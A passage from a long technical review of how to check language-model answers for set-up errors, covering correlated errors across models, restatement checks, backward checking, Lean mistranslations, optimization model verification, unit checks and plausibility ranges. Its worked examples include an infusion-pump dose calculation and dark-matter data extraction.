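How often that happens depends on the model and the task, and the most direct measurement comes from medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small models questions about scans and other pictures. When a model that had answered wrongly tried again without seeing its first answer, it made the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. If the rate were the same for word problems, 12.9% of the answers that passed in the earlier example of a hundred solutions would be wrong, compared with 15.8% after recomputation. A second reading by the same model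 would therefore be only slightly better.

Jin and colleagues got better results by asking a narrower question. When the first answer and the fresh one disagreed, they had the model name a visible detail that would settle the matter, then asked a new copy of the model about that detail alone, without showing it either answer. In the lawn problem, this would mean asking only whether Sara is paid for her first four mowings. The check overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the model had previously approved, but also 12% of the right ones. Since 76% of the wrong answers and 88% of the right ones survived, a right answer was only about 1.2 times as likely to survive as a wrong one.

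### How far different models share their mistakes

Having a second model check the work may not catch the error, because different models often choose the same wrong answer. Besides the collection of test results behind their 60% figure, Kim and colleagues analysed a larger one with 349 models and up to ten options per question. When two models both got a question in this larger collection wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

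The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, so that model in effect acted as a checker that solves each problem first. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, which gave weaker models too much credit. It also rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong, which gave stronger models too little credit.

Models can agree even more often on wrong answers to legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so the vote missed correct answers that some models had given. Ding also found that confident mistakes on difficult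 questions recurred across models from different companies more often than chance would explain.

Choosing a checker from another model family (a developer's group of related models) may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal state whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

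Checking for contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues also presented each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" with "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, both have made a mistake. In the models' written verdicts, this exposed 30–78% of the false claims that a pair had accepted, depending on the data. But a critic that misreads the problem as saying Sara is paid for every mowing will accept that claim and reject its opposite. Those verdicts are consistent, so the test cannot find the misreading.

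### Strength or independence

Agrawal and colleagues could not tell why gpt-oss-120b succeeded where the solvers failed, because it came from a different family, was about ten times the size of the largest of the small solvers, and had training in reasoning that the solvers lacked. They also did not test how well gpt-oss-120b answers the original problems directly. If it would have beaten every method in the table, much of the gain may come from replacing a weak solver with a strong one.

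Other experiments suggest that checkers work better when they are more independent of the solver. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models as checkers of their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Checking across families helped most and self-checking least. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Jin and colleagues had each of their six models judge wrong answers from all six, with the source hidden. After adjusting for each model's overall leniency, the odds that a model approved a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

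In the study by Lu, Teehan and colleagues, more accurate models were also no better at improving their own answers, though they were better at improving answers from other model families. This may be because strong models already check their work as they solve a problem. The Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and the DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Any mistakes that remain have survived that first check, and the same model is likely to miss them again.

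When the checker is a different model from the solver, though, its strength may matter more than its model family. Suppose that the solver and checker each misread 15% of problems and that the correlation between their misreadings is 0.36. By the formula for shared errors, the checker repeats 46% of the solver's misreadings. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 37%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker that misreads only 5% of problems reduces it to 24%.

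Both effects could therefore contribute to Agrawal and colleagues' results. They plan to vary the checker's size within one model family, which would help to separate the two. The distinction matters most for people who already use the best available model as their solver, because they can find an independent checker but not a stronger one.

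## Restating the problem from the solution

In the lawn problem, the critic quoted the right clause and still approved a solution that ignored it. Having the problem at hand can make a solution seem to fit. A restatement check first gives a model only the solution and has it write the problem that the solution would answer. Any difference between that problem and the original points to a set-up error.

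Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *RCoT*, gave an early full description of the method. In their worked example, Lana has 72 nickels and puts them into stacks of 8. ChatGPT divided 72 by 5, perhaps because a nickel is worth five cents, got 14.4 and answered 14 stacks. Recomputation confirms the division. The restatement check has five steps:

1. The model rebuilds the problem from the solution alone. In the rebuilt problem, Lana stacks 72 nickels in piles of 5.
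2. The model lists the conditions of both problems.
3. It takes each condition in turn and decides whether the other list implies it. "8 in each stack" doesn't follow from the rebuilt list, so the solution overlooked it. "Piles of 5" doesn't follow from the original list, so the solution invented it.
4. It compares the two questions. Both ask for the number of stacks.
5. It reports the differences and solves the problem again. This time ChatGPT calculated 72 ÷ 8 = 9.

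If the model finds no difference, the answer stands.

Comparing the original question with the one rebuilt from the solution can catch a correct answer to a different question. In another problem, a mailman has to give 4 pieces of junk mail to every house in 81 blocks, with 12 houses in each, and the task is to find how many pieces he should give each block. ChatGPT answered 3,888, the total for all the blocks. The rebuilt question was about that total, so it didn't match the original question about one block, for which the answer is 48.

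### Which errors a restatement exposes

For the pump errors, a faithful restatement should differ from the doctor's order as follows:

| Error | Rebuilt problem | Original problem |
|---|---|---|
| Taking 154 lb as 154 kg | The patient weighs 154 kg | 154 lb |
| Reading 800 mg for 400 mg | The bag holds 800 mg | 400 mg |
| Leaving out the weight | 5 micrograms per minute | 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute |
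| Multiplying by the concentration | No difference | |

The last error may not show up in the restated problem, because a problem states quantities and a question but rarely names the operation that connects them. The nurse who multiplies by the concentration instead of dividing still has the right dose, weight and concentration, and is still solving for the rate, the quantity the problem requires.

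Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers by hand:

| Error | Wrong answers | Reason found by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked condition | 6 | 5 |
| Invented condition | 31 | 16 |
| Misread question | 8 | 5 |
| Other, such as arithmetic or logic | 55 | 0 |

The check found the reason for 26 of the 100 errors. If the other 74 answers passed, then even if every right answer passed too, right answers were only about 1.35 times as likely to pass as wrong ones (a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.74). The check missed 19 of the 45 answers that misstated the problem, so for those errors the ratio is at most about 2.4. A pass is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, but a reported difference can show the solver what to correct.

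The gains in accuracy were modest. On GSM8K, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 82.0%, and that of the weaker LLaMA-13B-Chat from 36.9% to 39.8%. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 55.5%. Just telling ChatGPT to double-check its answers lowered its AQuA score to 42.7%.

ChatGPT was able to use good feedback. When Xue and colleagues read its GSM8K solutions and wrote the feedback themselves, its accuracy reached 94.6%. When they removed the explanations and said only that an answer was wrong, its accuracy was 86.3%. Most of the missed improvement therefore came from failing to find the errors or describing them badly.

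### Recovering a hidden number

Backward checking resembles restatement but tests a number instead of a text. The checker hides one of the numbers in the problem, takes the answer as given and tries to recover the hidden number. Xue and colleagues describe Self-Verification, a 2023 method by Weng and colleagues, as swapping conditions and answers in this way. Xue and colleagues object that the method can show only whether an answer is right, not which condition the solver got wrong.

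Whether it can tell even that depends on where the recovery starts. Let x be the hidden number and c the other numbers in the problem. The solver uses an equation f and gets the answer a = f(x, c). A checker who starts from the solver's equation looks for a number x′ such that

f(x′, c) = a.

Since the answer a was computed as f(x, c), the original x always satisfies f(x, c) = a, whether or not f fits the problem. The check runs the same calculation backwards, so it is as likely to pass with a wrong equation as with a right one, a likelihood ratio of 1.

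A checker who starts from the text writes a new equation, g, and looks for a number x′ such that

g(x′, c) = a.

The original x satisfies this only if g(x, c) = f(x, c), which means the checker's own equation would have given the same answer. A wrong answer can pass only if the checker's reading leads to the same wrong number.

In the university problem, suppose the checker hides the 300 professors and keeps the answer of 50 students. The solver's equation, 6S = P, gives back 300. The correct equation, S = 6P, gives 50 ÷ 6, or about 8.3 professors, which exposes the error. Similarly, in the pump problem, if the nurse multiplied by the concentration and got 33.5 mL an hour, reversing that calculation returns the ordered dose of 5 micrograms, while reversing the correct calculation gives 12.8.

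A checker who starts from the solver's equation can still catch a misread quantity if they work back to that quantity and compare it with the text. For example, working back from a rate of 6.5 mL an hour gives a bag of about 800 mg, but the label lists 400 mg. If the nurse left out the weight, the checker will find no weight in the equation, which also suggests an error.

Rounding can cause false alarms. Seventy-five nickels make 9 full stacks of 8, but working back from 9 gives 72 nickels.

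### Correct proofs of mistranslated statements

Proof assistants are about as thorough as mechanical checking can be, but they can still miss a set-up error. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer checks every step of the proof against the statement as written in Lean. Somebody has to translate that statement from ordinary language, and if they mistranslate it, a proof can pass every check and still prove the wrong statement.

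Subtraction is a common source of error. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. If the temperature is 3 degrees and falls by 5, a translation that uses natural numbers gives 0 degrees instead of −2, and Lean will accept a proof of that wrong answer. Natural-number division also drops the remainder, so 7 ÷ 2 = 3.

*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides translation errors into 28 classes in three groups. Semantic errors, such as a wrong coefficient or "and" confused with "or", change the mathematical content. Constraint errors misstate the conditions under which a claim holds, such as the range of a variable. Implementation errors, including the subtraction trap, occur when Lean calculates something other than what the notation suggests.

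*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of Lean specifications for computer programs, found language hazards of this kind in 48 of 80 problems. Some faulty specifications had passed an automatic equivalence check, and their defects became apparent only when Claude tried to write the proofs.

Experts make these mistakes too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, in which contributors had corrected 291 mistranslations. In at least 83% of these, the original statement was accurate and explicit, so the error arose in translation. Other cases revealed gaps in the original, such as one of Paul Erdős's problems, which needed several conditions that nobody had written down.

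#### When Lean checks a different proof

Lean can also confirm a theorem without confirming the proof that people read. OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and published a paper and a Lean version. OpenAI took the main Lean statement from the Google DeepMind collection, with only technical changes, so it did not have to write its own translation.

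Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper's intermediate steps with those of the Lean proof. One estimate in the paper controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest estimate in Lean needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The two arguments also sum different series. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof establishes the theorem but leaves the paper's own argument for people to check. They do not say that the paper's estimate is wrong.

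### Translating back into ordinary language

To check a formal statement by restating it, a model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and the same model or another one compares the result with the original problem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) uses this method in its work on a well-known set of competition problems. Some of the set's Lean statements had missing brackets, and others covered only non-negative numbers when the problem concerned all real numbers.

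Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FMC*, used it on Olympiad problems. DeepSeek-R1 translated each problem into Lean, a program checked the syntax, and DeepSeek-R1 translated the statement back. A model then judged whether the two versions had the same conditions and the same goal. In a sample of 100 problems, 58 statements passed the syntax check. The reported accuracies imply that 32 of these were faithful and 26 were wrong, and that three judges treated them as follows:

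| Judge | Faithful statements passed | Wrong statements passed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 of 32 | 13 of 26 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 of 32 | 7 of 26 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 of 32 | 23 of 26 | 1.1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved almost everything, so its approval was little evidence that a statement was correct. DeepSeek-R1, which Xie and colleagues chose for their dataset, approved half of the wrong statements.

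The method's reported success rate, 82% of 4,798 problems, is the share of problems whose translations passed this check. In the sample, 13 of the 43 statements that DeepSeek-R1 passed were wrong. The share of wrong statements in the dataset may be lower, because the dataset left out geometry problems and the sample included them.

Repeated attempts make the reported success rate harder to trust. In a smaller test without geometry, the rate rose from 60% with one attempt per problem to 91% with five. Some of that gain must be real, since a second attempt can fix a bad translation. But if a wrong translation has a 50% chance of passing, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five independent wrong attempts will pass.

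#### Reading the two versions side by side

A critic can also compare the Lean statement directly with the original. Wang, Huang and colleagues trained a small model to do this, and it caught 84% of the errors that Claude Sonnet 4 had planted in correct statements. Its F1 score was 0.88, only slightly above the score of about 0.86 that a critic would have got by rejecting everything, because three quarters of the test statements were wrong.

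The likelihood ratio is more informative. Calculated from the published figures, it is about 5 for the planted errors and about 2 for ConsistencyCheck, a collection of mistranslations that human experts had found in existing problem sets. The naturally occurring errors were evidently harder to recognise.

Larger models differed mainly in how strict they were. On ConsistencyCheck, GPT-5.2 caught 87% of the wrong statements but rejected more than a third of the right ones, so right statements passed at about 5 times the rate of wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected only about 2% of the right statements but missed half of the wrong ones, so its ratio was about 1.9. These figures are for direct reading and can't be compared with the results for translation back, which come from other models and problems.

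Besides using models, *Formal Conjectures* has people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every statement. Contributors also prove small test statements about new definitions, which can reveal, for instance, that a definition behaves oddly at zero. Automated provers regularly try to prove or disprove the conjectures, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find mistranslations. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a reason to reread the statement.

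### Reading optimization models back into words

Businesses use optimization models to make decisions such as which warehouses to open. The modeller specifies the decisions, the constraints on them and a quantity to maximise or minimise. A program called a solver then does the calculation, so almost any mistake the modeller makes is in the set-up.

*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks these models by restating them. A language model outlines the problem's type, variant and constraints, then uses the outline to write the optimization model. A second copy writes a new outline from the optimization model, and a third compares the two outlines. After the solver has run, the system also describes the solution in words and looks for absurdities. In one case, a closed warehouse was supplying 90 units to a customer, which pointed to a missing constraint that only open warehouses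 can supply customers.

With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the full system solved 45% of the 100 industrial problems in IndustryOR, compared with 24% when the same model answered directly. Without the comparison of outlines, the system solved 29%. On NL4Opt, a set of simpler problems, removing the comparison lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 91.5%.

The comparison of outlines caught 89% of errors in the objective, 83% of those in the variables and 67% of those in the constraints. It ignores numerical values by design, so it can't distinguish a warehouse capacity of 3,010 from one of 300,000. The description of the solution caught 72% of wrong values.

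The outlines therefore have roughly the opposite weakness to Xue and colleagues' lists of conditions. An outline of the pump calculation shows how the quantities are related, so it might reveal that the nurse multiplied by the concentration, but it would not show that 800 mg had been used in place of 400 mg.

A misreading in the first outline is harder to catch. The model writes the optimization model from that outline and then compares the result with the outline, so both can contain the same mistake. Song and colleagues' engineering simulations had a related problem, because the checker relied on specifications that the models had misread.

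### How a restatement can lose the error

A model may silently correct a mistake while restating it. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The claim is true, but anyone who took the Lean proof as a check of the written one would have approved a faulty argument. Similarly, if a drug usually comes in 400 mg bags, a restater might write 400 where the nurse's solution has 800.

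Many solutions begin by repeating the problem, so the restater may also copy the original wording. If a solution states that there are six times as many students as professors and then wrongly writes 6S = P, the restater can reproduce the sentence and ignore the equation. Removing the sentence would prevent this, but the restater would then have to guess what S and P stand for. Lean statements carry a similar risk, because a model can translate "a − b" back as "a minus b" even where Lean would turn a negative result into 0. Wang, Huang and colleagues warn that translating back can hide errors and often fails to detect them.

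A faithful restatement exposes an error only if the comparison with the original problem catches the difference. In one of Xue and colleagues' examples, Rebecca has 9 eggs, 99 bananas and 27 marbles, and wants to split the eggs into groups of 3. The rebuilt problem grouped all the items, which would make 45 groups instead of 3. ChatGPT rated the two texts as essentially the same when it compared them as a whole, but a condition-by-condition comparison showed that only the eggs needed grouping.

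Comparing whole texts lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.0% with no check to 74.2%, so the revisions must have spoiled more answers than they fixed.

Differences are especially easy to miss when the original leaves something unsaid. One of Xie and colleagues' Olympiad problems concerned the angle bisectors of a triangle. The Lean version required each angle to be between 0 and 180 degrees, but did not require the three to add up to 180. It also left out part of what the solver had to prove. It still passed both the syntax check and the comparison.

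The model can also find a difference in the comparison but misjudge what matters. In another of Xue and colleagues' examples, a series has 11 books and 17 movies, and someone has read 7 of the books and watched 21 of the movies. The question is how many more movies the person has watched than books they have read, so the expected answer is 21 − 7 = 14. ChatGPT treated watching 21 out of 17 movies as impossible, changed the 21 to 17 and answered 10. The check's feedback was that the person might not own all the books. ChatGPT apologised, kept the 17 and answered 10 again.

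## Checking units and the size of the answer

A checker can spot some wrong answers without going back to the problem. A pump rate can't be in milligrams, and it can't be 0.19 mL an hour if no adult needs so little. Checking the units and size of an answer takes less work than solving the problem again, but it catches only errors that change the units or the size.

Pounds and kilograms are different units of the same dimension, mass. In a dimension check, the checker multiplies and divides the units along with the numbers and tests whether the result has the unit the question requires.

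### Units in the pump calculation

The pump rate must be in millilitres per hour. Multiplying micrograms per kilogram per minute by kilograms gives micrograms per minute. Multiplying by 60 minutes per hour and dividing by 1,000 micrograms per milligram gives milligrams per hour. Dividing that by milligrams per millilitre gives millilitres per hour, as required.

| What the nurse does | Unit of the result | Check |
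|---|---|---|
| Sets it up correctly | mL/h | Passes |
| Multiplies by the concentration | mg²/(mL·h) | Fails |
| Leaves out the weight | mL/(kg·h) | Fails |
| Uses 154 lb and keeps the unit | mL·lb/(kg·h) | Fails |
| Writes 154 lb as 154 kg | mL/h | Passes |
| Reads 800 mg for 400 mg | mL/h | Passes |

The leftover units can also show how to correct the mistake. If the nurse leaves out the weight, the result is 0.19 mL per kilogram per hour, which is the correct rate per kilogram. Multiplying it by the patient's weight, 69.853 kg, gives 13.1 mL an hour. If the nurse uses the weight in pounds, the result is 28.9 with "lb/kg" left over. A pound is 0.4536 kg, so multiplying 28.9 by 0.4536 also gives 13.1 mL an hour.

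A unit check works only if the nurse copies the units along with the numbers. If the nurse writes 154 without a unit and later assumes kilograms, the units will still cancel. They will also cancel if the nurse drops "per kilogram" and copies the order as 5 micrograms per minute. Even with every unit copied correctly, the check will miss the misread bag, because 800 mg and 400 mg have the same unit.

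### Wrong answers in the right unit

Multiplying by a pure number doesn't change a unit, so a wrong factor of 2, a wrong percentage or a missing ½ passes a unit check. A wrong conversion factor passes too. If a nurse divides by "100 micrograms per milligram" instead of 1,000, the units still cancel. Adding instead of subtracting also leaves the unit unchanged.

Unit systems usually treat counts as pure numbers, so both 6S = P and S = 6P pass a unit check. Labelling the counts can help. If the 6 means "students per professor", then 6 × P comes out in students, as it should, while 6 × S comes out in students squared per professor. But if a solver takes the 6 to mean "professors per student", 6 × S comes out in professors, and the wrong equation, 6S = P, still passes. Labels would have helped with the contact lenses, where $180 ÷ 180 lenses gives dollars per lens but the answer should be in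 dollars per pair.

Many set-up errors confuse two quantities of the same kind, so checking the units does not catch them. The combined length of two trains is in metres, like the length of one. The answer is in dollars whether Sara is paid for every mowing or only after the fourth. In the experiment by Lu, Geng and Luo, all six wrong answers that replaced right ones would have passed an ordinary dimension check.

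A correct formula can also fail the check. The Cockcroft–Gault formula multiplies years by kilograms and divides by milligrams per decilitre, yet its result is in millilitres per minute. The units don't match because the formula's constants have unwritten units. The gas-viscosity formula in the engineering study by Gull and colleagues has the same problem, since its constant works only with grams and ångströms. Anyone checking such a formula first has to find out the units of its constants.

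### Unit errors that models carry forward

A model continuing someone else's solution may use a number without checking its unit. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to school word problems and asked them to finish, once with the original steps and once with the unit changed. In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the question asks for the total in hours. The original solution reaches 240 minutes, while the altered one gives the same time as 14,400 seconds.

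Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.2%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 97% to 77% and GPT 5.2 from 99% to 91%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 100% to 98%. In a problem that asked for minutes, GPT-4o-mini continued the calculation with a value that had been changed to seconds and answered 9,600 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected a similar change and converted the value back.

The altered steps were correct, since 14,400 seconds is 240 minutes, so checking those steps alone would have found no error. The mistake came later, when a model treated the number as if it were in the original unit or left the answer in the new one. Planted arithmetic errors lowered accuracy more on average, by 18 points, but had little effect on the larger models. GPT 5.2 lost 7 points to arithmetic errors and 8 to unit changes.

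The test probably exaggerates the problem. Some questions, such as "How long will it take?", don't name a unit, so a correct answer in seconds could count as wrong. The test gave each model only 100 problems with changed units, and just two of the 13 drops were statistically significant. One of those two, GPT-4o-mini's, was significant only by a lenient standard.

Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, avoided the problem of missing units by naming a unit in every question. He changed the units in the problems, for example from metres to centimetres, but still asked for the answer in metres. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated 11 × 330 = 3,630 centimetres, but then gave the total length as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3 metres.

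Mistral solved 98.0% of 1,000 problems in their original units but only 69.9% after the units were changed. Of its 301 errors, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. The model had apparently calculated the right number in the smaller unit but labelled it with the larger one. A check of the final answer alone would pass "3,630 metres", because the question asks for metres. To catch the error, the checker must compare that line with the one before it, which gives the same number in centimetres.

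The other four systems solved 97.1–99.9% of the same problems. Mistral's errors were concentrated in two of the four problem types, and it answered without a separate reasoning phase, so this is a weakness of one model in one setting.

Asking the same question in several forms and comparing the answers was a poor way to find errors. Atta-Duncan tried this on 120 of the problems, rewriting quantities as fractions, percentages or smaller units. Across all the models, the answers disagreed in 122 cases, and only one of these pointed to a wrong final answer. There were few errors to find in the answers to the original wording, and rewriting the problems gave the models new chances to make mistakes.

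### Software that checks units

Some programming languages check units before a program runs. *Decidable By Construction* (2026), a paper on such checks, gives an example based on Newton's law, force = mass × acceleration. The compiler (the software that translates the program for the computer) accepts force minus mass times acceleration, because both terms are in newtons. If the programmer writes velocity instead of acceleration, the compiler rejects the line. It would still accept force minus twice the mass times the acceleration, and it can't detect a wrong value for the mass.

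Software can do this by representing each dimension as a list of exponents, as *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) describes for a program that searches for formulas to fit data. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. The pump calculation needs three exponents:

| Quantity | Length | Time | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered dose (mass per mass per time) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
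| Weight | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Concentration (mass per volume) | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Dose × weight ÷ concentration | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Dose × weight × concentration | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Dose ÷ concentration | 3 | −1 | −1 |

A rate in volume per time has exponents of 3 for length, −1 for time and 0 for mass, so only dose × weight ÷ concentration passes a dimensional check. Pounds and kilograms have the same exponents, so software that compares only dimensions would accept 154 lb in place of 154 kg unless it also stored and converted the units.

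The formula-searching program applies these rules to single operations and then to the whole formula. The rules are linear equations in the exponents, so the program can solve them exactly and discard impossible formulas before fitting the rest to data, which is slower.

The formulas that remain may still be wrong. In *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026), a language model plans the analysis of physical data and calls other programs to carry it out. The system checks the dimensions of each quantity against a reference collection of 247 entries. In one test, it looked for a formula for the speed of a conducting fluid in a magnetic field. Dimensional analysis reduced six quantities to two combinations whose units cancel, but it also allowed any mixture of the two. The system needed 483 simulated flows to choose one, and the data showed that the magnetic field hardly mattered over the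 range tested, which the units could not have revealed.

#### Comparing quantities with their source

A program can also compare the quantities in a text with those in its source. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) describes one built for summaries of scientific papers. It extracts each number with its unit, tests whether the dimensions agree, and looks for values that differ by a factor of ten or more. For example, it should flag a summary that changes a concentration of 12 nanomolar to 12 milligrams per millilitre.

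On 1,500 pairs of sentences, the program's F1 score was 62% for wrong units and 61% for wrong scale. Six ready-made neural fact-checkers scored 0% on scale, perhaps partly because such tools usually indicate only whether a source supports a claim. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% on units and 97% on scale.

The program accepted only 48% of summaries that correctly converted a quantity to a different unit, such as 95 °C to 368.15 kelvin. A small trained model accepted 37%, and this rose to 98% after Zhang added converted quantities to its training examples.

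This kind of comparison could be useful for calculations because it goes back to the original numbers. But the tenfold threshold is too loose for the pump. Replacing 154 lb with 154 kg changes the weight by a factor of 2.2, and the misread bag is off by a factor of 2, so both errors would pass the scale test.

### How often a range catches an error

A sanity bound is a range that must contain the answer and is known without solving the problem. It can catch some wrong factors that a dimension check misses, depending on how large the error is and how wide the range is.

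Suppose the right answer, T, lies between L and U, and the solver's answer is too large by a factor k. The check rejects the answer if kT is greater than U, which happens when T is greater than U/k. Suppose also that right answers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that one between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 4 and 8. On that scale, the whole range has length ln(U/L), and the part above U/k has length ln k. The chance of catching the error is therefore

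ln k ÷ ln(U/L),

or 1 if k is at least U/L. The same formula applies to answers that are too small by a factor k, which fall below L instead.

| Answer wrong by a factor of | Tenfold range | Hundredfold range | Thousandfold range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| 2.2 (pounds taken as kilograms) | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 67% |

With a tenfold range, an answer that is too large by a factor of 2.2 has a 66% chance of passing. If every right answer passes, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.5, so a pass is only weak evidence against an error of that size. An answer that is off by a factor of 10 or more never passes.

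Right answers may cluster near the middle of the range, which makes small errors harder to catch. In a range from 1 to 10, the middle on a logarithmic scale is about 3.2. If the right answer is there, a wrong result falls outside the range only when it is off by a factor of more than about 3.2.

### The dose range on a drug label

The pump order fits dopamine, a drug for patients in shock. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* recommends starting at 2 to 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute and increasing the dose as needed to no more than 50. The wrong pump rates would give the patient these doses:

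| Error | Pump rate (mL/h) | Dose received (micrograms/kg/min) | Within 2–50? | Within 2–5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 5.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplies by the concentration | 33.5 | 12.8 | Yes | No |
| Reads 800 mg for 400 mg | 6.5 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Takes 154 lb as 154 kg | 28.9 | 11.0 | Yes | No |
| Leaves out the weight | 0.19 | 0.07 | No | No |

The full range catches only the missing weight. Lowering the ceiling from 50 to 20 would make no difference, because the highest dose in the table is 12.8. If the checker knows this is the patient's starting dose, the range of 2 to 5 catches three of the four errors. But that range would cause false alarms later, when the doctor had good reason to increase the dose.

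The checker must calculate the dose from the patient's actual weight and the actual bag, because reversing the nurse's calculation always gives 5 micrograms. One way to avoid this problem is to set limits on the pump rate. For adults weighing 40 to 150 kg and a bag with 1.6 mg per millilitre, doses of 2 to 50 micrograms correspond to rates of 3 to 281 mL an hour. Only the rate of 0.19 mL an hour falls outside this range.

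A limit on the bag's strength wouldn't catch the misreading either. DrugCentral, an online drug database, lists dopamine bags with 400 mg in 250 mL and 800 mg in 250 mL, so both concentrations are plausible. It also lists 800 mg in 500 mL, which has the same concentration as the first. A nurse could read "800 mg" correctly, mistake the 500 mL bag for the 250 mL one, and set the pump at half the right rate.

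### Powers of ten in dark-matter data

Bounds are most useful where errors are large, as in a project to collect the results of dark-matter experiments. Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, used language models to read limits from physics papers. Each limit is a curve that shows how strongly particles of a given mass could interact with ordinary matter or light without an experiment having detected them. This strength is called the coupling.

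Some papers plot the coupling, and others plot its square, its inverse or a related quantity such as a lifetime. Mistaking one of these quantities for another can shift a curve by many powers of ten, even if the model has read every point correctly.

One paper plotted the square of a coupling. Sometimes the language model took the square root while reading the graph and the conversion program took it again, and sometimes neither took it. Both mistakes produced errors of about eight orders of magnitude. Yuan and Ramanathan then had the model return the plotted values unchanged and did all conversions in one program, which reduced the error to 0.04 orders of magnitude, or about 10%. A dimension check would not have caught either mistake, because the coupling and its square are both dimensionless.

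The model could still convert a value and then label it as unconverted, so the researchers added a magnitude test. Suppose a coupling should be about 10⁻¹². Its square is about 10⁻²⁴, far below the range expected for the coupling. If the model outputs 10⁻¹² labeled as a square, the program treats the label as wrong and leaves the number unchanged. Taking the square root would give 10⁻⁶, a million times too large. In one real case, the test prevented an error of six powers of ten and left the curve within about 15% of the reference.

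#### Allowed ranges and their limits

The system also had a broad allowed range for each type of coupling and for the particle's mass. If the middle value of a curve's couplings fell outside its range, the system tried a fixed list of powers of ten from unit prefixes, such as the million between electronvolts and megaelectronvolts, rather than whatever factor fit the data. It switched off this correction when the plotted quantity was uncertain, because the square of a coupling, even when read correctly, can look like a coupling with a missing prefix.

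In a run on 329 papers, another check rejected 26 curves that differed too much from values in the papers' text. Yuan and Ramanathan didn't count how many of the rejected curves were right, so the catch rate and the number of false alarms are unknown. Some large errors got through the check. For one rare type of coupling, with only two papers, the typical error was still seven powers of ten.

An error in the conversion program could also go unnoticed in the evaluation, because the researchers used the program to convert both the extracted curve and the reference curve before comparing them. A hundredfold error in a conversion factor would scale both curves equally, so the comparison would not reveal it. The researchers therefore tested the factors separately against the repository's own code and the published physics.

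Claude Fable 5 did much better working freely than inside the system with these fixed rules. With tools for reading files and running code, it met the standard for successful extraction on 52.6% of the curves, compared with 20.9% inside the fixed system. Success required most of the mass range to match and at least 90% of the compared values to be within a factor of two. The free version could choose how to read each graph, use the paper's own equations for conversions and compare its results with the text. The study didn't test the free version with the magnitude checks added, so the result doesn't show that the checks are useless. But keeping answers within a plausible range is clearly far from enough to make them right.

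### Who supplies the range

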